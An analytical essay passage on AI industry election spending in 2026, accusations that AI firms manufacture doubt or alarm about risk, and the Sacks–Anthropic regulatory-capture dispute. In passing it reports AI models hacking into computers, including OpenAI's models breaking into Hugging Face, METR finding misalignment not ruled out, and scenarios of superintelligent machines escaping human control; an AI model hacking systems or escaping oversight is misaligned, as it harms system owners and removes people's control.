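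This is closer to manufactured confusion than the candidate advertisements are. Strahle's opinion may be sincere, and much of what she said was too vague to be false. But her followers could not know that the message came from a group with an interest in lighter regulation, so they had no particular reason to discount it. They may also treat an influencer's advice more like a friend's than a company's.

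Supporters of regulation used social media in similar ways. *Politico* found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts supporting Bores, along with evidence linking them to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

AI companies reportedly spent $383 million on television advertising for their products in 2025, about ten times what Leading the Future's committees spent on federal races in the whole election cycle. Most of these advertisements try to sell a chatbot, so they don't need to mention regulation or AI's dangers, but they may still make AI seem familiar and useful. In the experiment on AI and the environment, favourable information made people keener on AI products but barely reduced their support for regulation. Television advertising could have the same effect, and companies might be satisfied with more interest in their products.

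Fewer election advertisements openly defended AI. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backs Republicans, promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". Its candidate, Senator Roger Marshall, lost. The group had spent only $81,000 on the race, so his defeat is weak evidence of whether the argument could work with more spending.

### Spending rose and opinion stayed bad

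Opinion of AI did not improve during a period of record spending on AI advertising, which suggests that the advertising does not persuade people easily. Most Americans in the September AP-NORC poll still thought AI was developing too fast. FiftyPlusOne (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May in which only 10% said AI was having a positive effect on society. The industry had much more money than it needed to reach nearly every voter, but many places still voted against its data centres.

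This suggests that the industry's persuasion was weak, but nobody knows what opinion would have been without the spending. Suppose the share of people worried about AI would have risen from 50% to 62%, but advertising held it to 57%. The campaign would have worked, but polls would still have shown a rise of seven points. Other things changed at the same time, including electricity prices, fears about jobs and news of AI systems breaking into computers. Companies may also have advertised more because opinion was getting worse.

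Pew's series on concern about AI stops in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future began, and later polls can't extend it. So it is safer to say that public opinion of AI stayed negative during the campaign than to say exactly how much it worsened.

Most of the election advertisements made no arguments for AI, so they aren't evidence of whether people resist such arguments. The influencer videos and product advertisements are more relevant, but critics of AI were advertising too. A better test would have been to randomly assign some areas to see advertisements about AI and others to see none, then poll both. In experiments, political advertising generally has small effects that fade, so the most likely explanation here is that the advertising was only weakly persuasive.

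### Influence without persuasion

A super PAC can influence legislators even if it hardly moves voters. Suppose that supporting a strict AI law would gain a member of Congress half a percentage point at the next election, since few people vote on the issue, and that a hostile campaign would lose the member two points. If the member thinks the chance of such a campaign is more than one in four, staying quiet is safer. Leading the Future could make the threat believable by attacking just one well-known supporter of regulation, and its unspent money can deter legislators just as effectively.

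There are signs that Leading the Future intended this. According to an analysis on the forum LessWrong, cited in *The Influence Machine*, the network wanted to "make an example" of Bores, and members of Congress were being advised not to support AI safety. This evidence is second-hand, comes from unnamed contacts, and appears on a forum where many people worry about AI risk and have reason to be suspicious of the network.

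The cryptocurrency industry set the precedent for the AI networks' election spending. The crypto super PAC Fairshake claimed credit when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator critical of the industry, lost his seat in 2024. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that opposing crypto was "a good way to end your career". In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that legislators now have much less reason to be afraid. The AI networks' losses should have a similar effect. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

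The money could even become a liability for the candidates it supports. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If voters start to punish candidates for accepting the industry's help, as Andrews encouraged them to do in South Carolina, some candidates will ask the super PACs to stay away. But voters can do this only if they know who paid, which gives unpopular donors another reason to use committees with neutral names.

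Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says that "2028 will show who actually cares". It supported dozens of candidates in this election, many of whom will sit in the new Congress. The Campaign Legal Center argues that such spending shapes what legislators do in office as well as who gets elected. A researcher could test this by comparing the pre-emption votes of members who received the money with those of similar members who didn't. The researcher would need to match the two groups on what they had said about AI before the money arrived, because both networks looked for candidates who already agreed with them. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so there are no votes to compare yet.

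## Whether the industry gains more from doubt or from alarm

Much of the money in the 2026 election came from people who could gain or lose from AI rules, and each side accuses the other of misleading the public for profit. Critics say AI companies hide the dangers of their products, as cigarette makers did. They also say the companies invent dangers to impress investors and frighten legislators. A company could do both, by downplaying harms it might be liable for while exaggerating catastrophes that nobody can sue over. But both accusations usually rest on what a company stands to gain, which is weak evidence that it has misled anyone.

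### A forecast of manufactured doubt

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked whether companies might use scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) as the tobacco industry had used scepticism about the link between smoking and cancer. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. He thought much of the existing doubt was honest, and he took no side on whether it was correct.

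Baum expected politicised doubt to work even better for AI than it had for other industries. The people who understand AI best are also the ones building it, whereas tobacco growers were not the leading experts on cancer. Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, partly because exaggerated promises had led to their field losing its funding in the 1970s, so companies would not need to pay for sceptics. No experiment could safely settle the question. Companies like Google and Facebook also control the way many people get their information.

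These conditions still hold, but companies have mostly not behaved as Baum feared. One of the corporate sceptics he named was Eric Schmidt, who had recently been executive chairman of Google's parent company. In 2016 Schmidt had asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use. Meta has behaved more as Baum forecast. Nick Clegg, while he was its president of global affairs, dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative and said current problems deserved full attention.

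Baum was right that companies and investors would spend heavily against regulation, but their election advertisements rarely disputed that AI was dangerous, because they rarely mentioned AI. The loudest doubt has come from politicians. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans in Washington who dismiss apocalyptic warnings as a money grab by companies they distrust. Baum had briefly considered that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. Critics now accuse companies of this far more often than they accuse them of spreading doubt, the subject of most of Baum's paper.

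### The case that alarm pays

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the campaigning non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the industry gained from alarm. In early 2023, he says, politicians were dealing with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU's AI Act threatened profits. Executives then began to warn that AI could wipe out civilisation. In his account, these warnings made the present harms look small and gave the impression that only the companies building AI could control it.

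Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed it stopped work. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says the executives may have made a secret agreement, but he thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

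The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March letter, which came from the Future of Life Institute. A sincere signatory might still have kept working, because a company that stopped alone would lose customers without making anyone much safer if its competitors carried on. When the warnings were at their peak, EU negotiators added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had lacked. If executives were using alarm to weaken the AI Act, the alarm at first had the opposite effect.

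Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the Act a few months after her speech. But the Commission's main proposal to delay the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came 26 months after the speech, and officials justified it by citing missing technical standards, not extinction. Kayser-Bril also contrasts 2023 with earlier official documents, including one from the US government in 2016, that did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. The White House's best-known AI report of that year did describe a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control, but it concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy, so he is right that governments' priorities changed.

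### From hype to neglect

Kayser-Bril's argument is a version of the distraction hypothesis, which Swoboda and colleagues break into steps. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would lead anyone to neglect present harms.

Hype did grow, and investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and its success could explain both the investment and the fear. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the fear caused the investment, although they did not test how investors respond to warnings. At least one investor, Gavin Baker, thinks the warnings are costing the industry money. He complained in August 2026 that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was turning the public against AI, making business harder and feeding opposition to data centres.

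Greater investment also need not lead to neglect, since some of the money could pay for work on present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The Zurich experiments showed no consistent sign that individuals were distracted from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. He thinks the argument has not held for policy either, because campaigners on present harms and on catastrophes have often benefited from each other's work.

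This is a good reply to the claim that governments stopped caring about present harms, but not to the claim that they would have done more if they had never heard of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues picked examples of action, and nobody can observe the laws that legislators would have passed without those warnings. The paper accepts that some measures compete for resources. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the conclusion.

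### A worry older than the companies

AI companies did not invent the danger, because people worried about it long before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines replacing humans in 1863. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines, and wrote that human safety depended on the machines being docile enough to tell people how to control them.

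*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a Slate Star Codex blog post, disputed the writer Ted Chiang's claim that fear of superintelligent AI came from Silicon Valley. The modern theory came mainly from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and scientists such as Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology billionaires did. Researchers without a company to promote still share the worry. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 largely to criticise technology companies freely.

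This history shows that companies did not invent the fear, but a company can still exploit an old idea that people sincerely hold. The companies' founders and the outside researchers also read many of the same books and went to many of the same conferences, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

### Serious enough to fear, too uncertain to regulate

Doubt and alarm can also work together. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety research to steer governments away from binding law. Drawing on the legal scholar Tim Wu, it distinguishes techniques that help a company avoid existing law from those that help it shape future law. For example, privacy rules may no longer apply once a company encrypts data or replaces it with synthetic data.

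Their best example is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add safeguards if a model passes a threshold, and describe the tests as scientific enough to detect this. Yet when legislators propose making such duties mandatory, companies stress that the science is immature. In its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the "nascency" of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature.

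The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because a company can act on an imperfect test and change it the next month, whereas a legislature that writes the test into law may be stuck with it for years. But if the tests are too weak to support a law, they are also too weak to reassure the public that voluntary safeguards are enough. In its October 2026 review, METR judged that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, which supports this half of the criticism.

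Yew and Judge are careful about intent. They describe how companies can use these techniques, and they accept that a technique may also do what its makers promise. That makes their argument hard to refute by pointing to sincere engineers, but it leaves open whether safety testing has stopped a law. California's SB 53 is a mixed case. It requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which voluntary commitments were supposedly meant to prevent, but it lets each company write its own.

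### Sacks against Anthropic

Others accuse Anthropic of pushing too hard for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In his account, Anthropic scares governments into passing rules that it can afford to obey and its smaller rivals can't. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme, and that if rules suppressed open-source models, businesses that now use them would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic.

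Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied a week after Sacks's post in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but said Congress was moving too slowly to wait for it.

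The exemption is a good answer to the concern about start-ups, but the law could still favour the very largest companies over other large companies. If compliance cost every covered company $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but about 0.015% for Anthropic at the annual rate of $65 billion it had reportedly reached by August 2026. The exemption also does not help a small firm that builds on an open model if the model's developer stops releasing it. But a rule that costs OpenAI and Google as much as it costs Anthropic gives Anthropic no advantage over these main competitors.

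The argument resumed that August. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", but Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly denied it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that he wanted to leave room for open models. He blamed the public's dislike of AI on a lack of trust, and thought the fairest criticism of the industry was that it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised.

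Sacks predicted that a regulator would make new models wait in long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. His example counters the claim that any regulation ends competition. But training an advanced AI model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so rules might affect competition more in an industry that already has few competitors.

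### Motives that explain everything

Critics disagree about which financial motive lies behind Anthropic's warnings. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company needs to keep its place in a small group of dominant firms unless its revenue keeps rising extremely fast. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" in the run-up to Anthropic's public share offering.

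A company might warn about AI because it is short of money, wants to protect its lead, or is about to sell shares. Any of these explanations could be true, but if a company's financial position can explain the warning whatever that position is, the explanation predicts very little. Calling for the industry to slow down is also an odd way to raise a share price that depends on expected growth, unless investors take the call as proof of how powerful the product is.

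People have applied the same reasoning to those who deny the danger. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that researchers and executives whose careers and shares depend on unrestricted AI development will find it hard to accept that their work is unsafe. Critics can therefore cite the same executive's shares to explain either a warning or a denial. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist specialising in AI safety, so his own standing depends on people taking the danger seriously.

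Bayes' rule shows how much a motive should matter:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real) / (chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 3. If a company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it was not, its warning triples the odds, and the reader should move to 50%. If alarm is so profitable that the company would warn 90% of the time either way, the warning is not evidence, and the reader should stay at 25% rather than go lower.

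A company's warning would be evidence against a danger only if the company were more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. That is possible, because a real danger may bring lawsuits while an imaginary one may bring only publicity. But critics would have to show that the company behaves this way, and pointing to its wish to make money is not enough.

The same calculation applies to a company's reassurances and to people outside the companies. Safety groups raise money from people who fear a catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch campaigns on present harms and gains if attention returns to those harms. Sacks and Baker are investors, and rules could reduce the value of their investments. In each case readers should look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) comes close to this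 position. The digital rights group says nobody can really trust what "self-interested billionaires" say about AI, but still calls for strict regulation because it thinks the technology is dangerous.

### Telling a sincere warning from a strategy

Private documents would be the best evidence of whether an AI company is inventing dangers. Exxon's files were more alarming than its advertisements, but the files of a company inventing dangers should be calmer than its public statements. METR has read both private and public material from Anthropic and found the private material more alarming on two points. The company's monitoring looked weaker in private than in public, and its research had probably sped up slightly more than its public wording suggested. These comparisons cover particular risk reports, not Amodei's predictions, but on these points Anthropic does not appear to have exaggerated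 its own dangers.

A leak in October 2026 also made it possible to compare Anthropic's public statements with a draft federal AI safety bill that it had privately given to a few congressional offices. Under Sacks's theory, we would expect the bill to be full of burdens. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, criticised the company from the other side, for being willing to accept a compromise he thought unacceptable. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some of what it wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's call to slow down were too new. That may be true, but when a company warns of catastrophe in public and asks for less in private, people may suspect that it cares more about getting credit for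 the warning than about passing the law.

Actions that cost money are also informative, because a company that only wanted publicity would avoid them. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs for longer, after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic also fought the Pentagon over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that a judge granted Anthropic an injunction in March 2026, but that a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk in September.

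None of these actions is conclusive. OpenAI had a legal and commercial interest in preventing another break-in, refusing Chinese customers may also hold back competitors, and the Pentagon dispute was not about extinction. Individuals' sacrifices are easier to interpret. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) scorns a 27-year-old who left Anthropic after four months because he thought AI threatened humanity's existence, and considers such fears a distraction from the collapse of ordinary regulation. Bode may be right, but giving up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies is good evidence that the man meant what he said, though not that he was correct or that Anthropic was sincere.

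Outsiders can most easily compare a company's warnings with its lobbying, and at many companies the two conflict. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", although the bill covered only a narrow class of models and some companies had just agreed to cooperate with the government on safety research. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that Public Citizen similarly accused AI companies of warning about cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation.

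Such accusations should name the company, because companies differ. Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* notes that Anthropic broke with its rivals by pushing for safety rules, though its record on SB 1047 was mixed. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the company opposed SB 1047, and its president has helped fund the main super PAC against strict rules. The two men may simply disagree, and a personal donation is not company policy. But a legislator who hears OpenAI's warnings can reasonably ask which binding rule the company would support.

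For the industry as a whole, alarm looks like a poor way to avoid regulation. Warnings raised demand for political action in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, and investors such as Baker want fewer of them. Traditional doubt is still useful in court, where Meta and YouTube argued in 2026 that the evidence did not prove their products had harmed anyone. An AI company that wants to delay a law may do best to agree that the danger is serious but say the science is too young for binding rules. This gives it a reputation for responsibility without committing it to anything, and it can keep using the argument for as long as the science remains uncertain.
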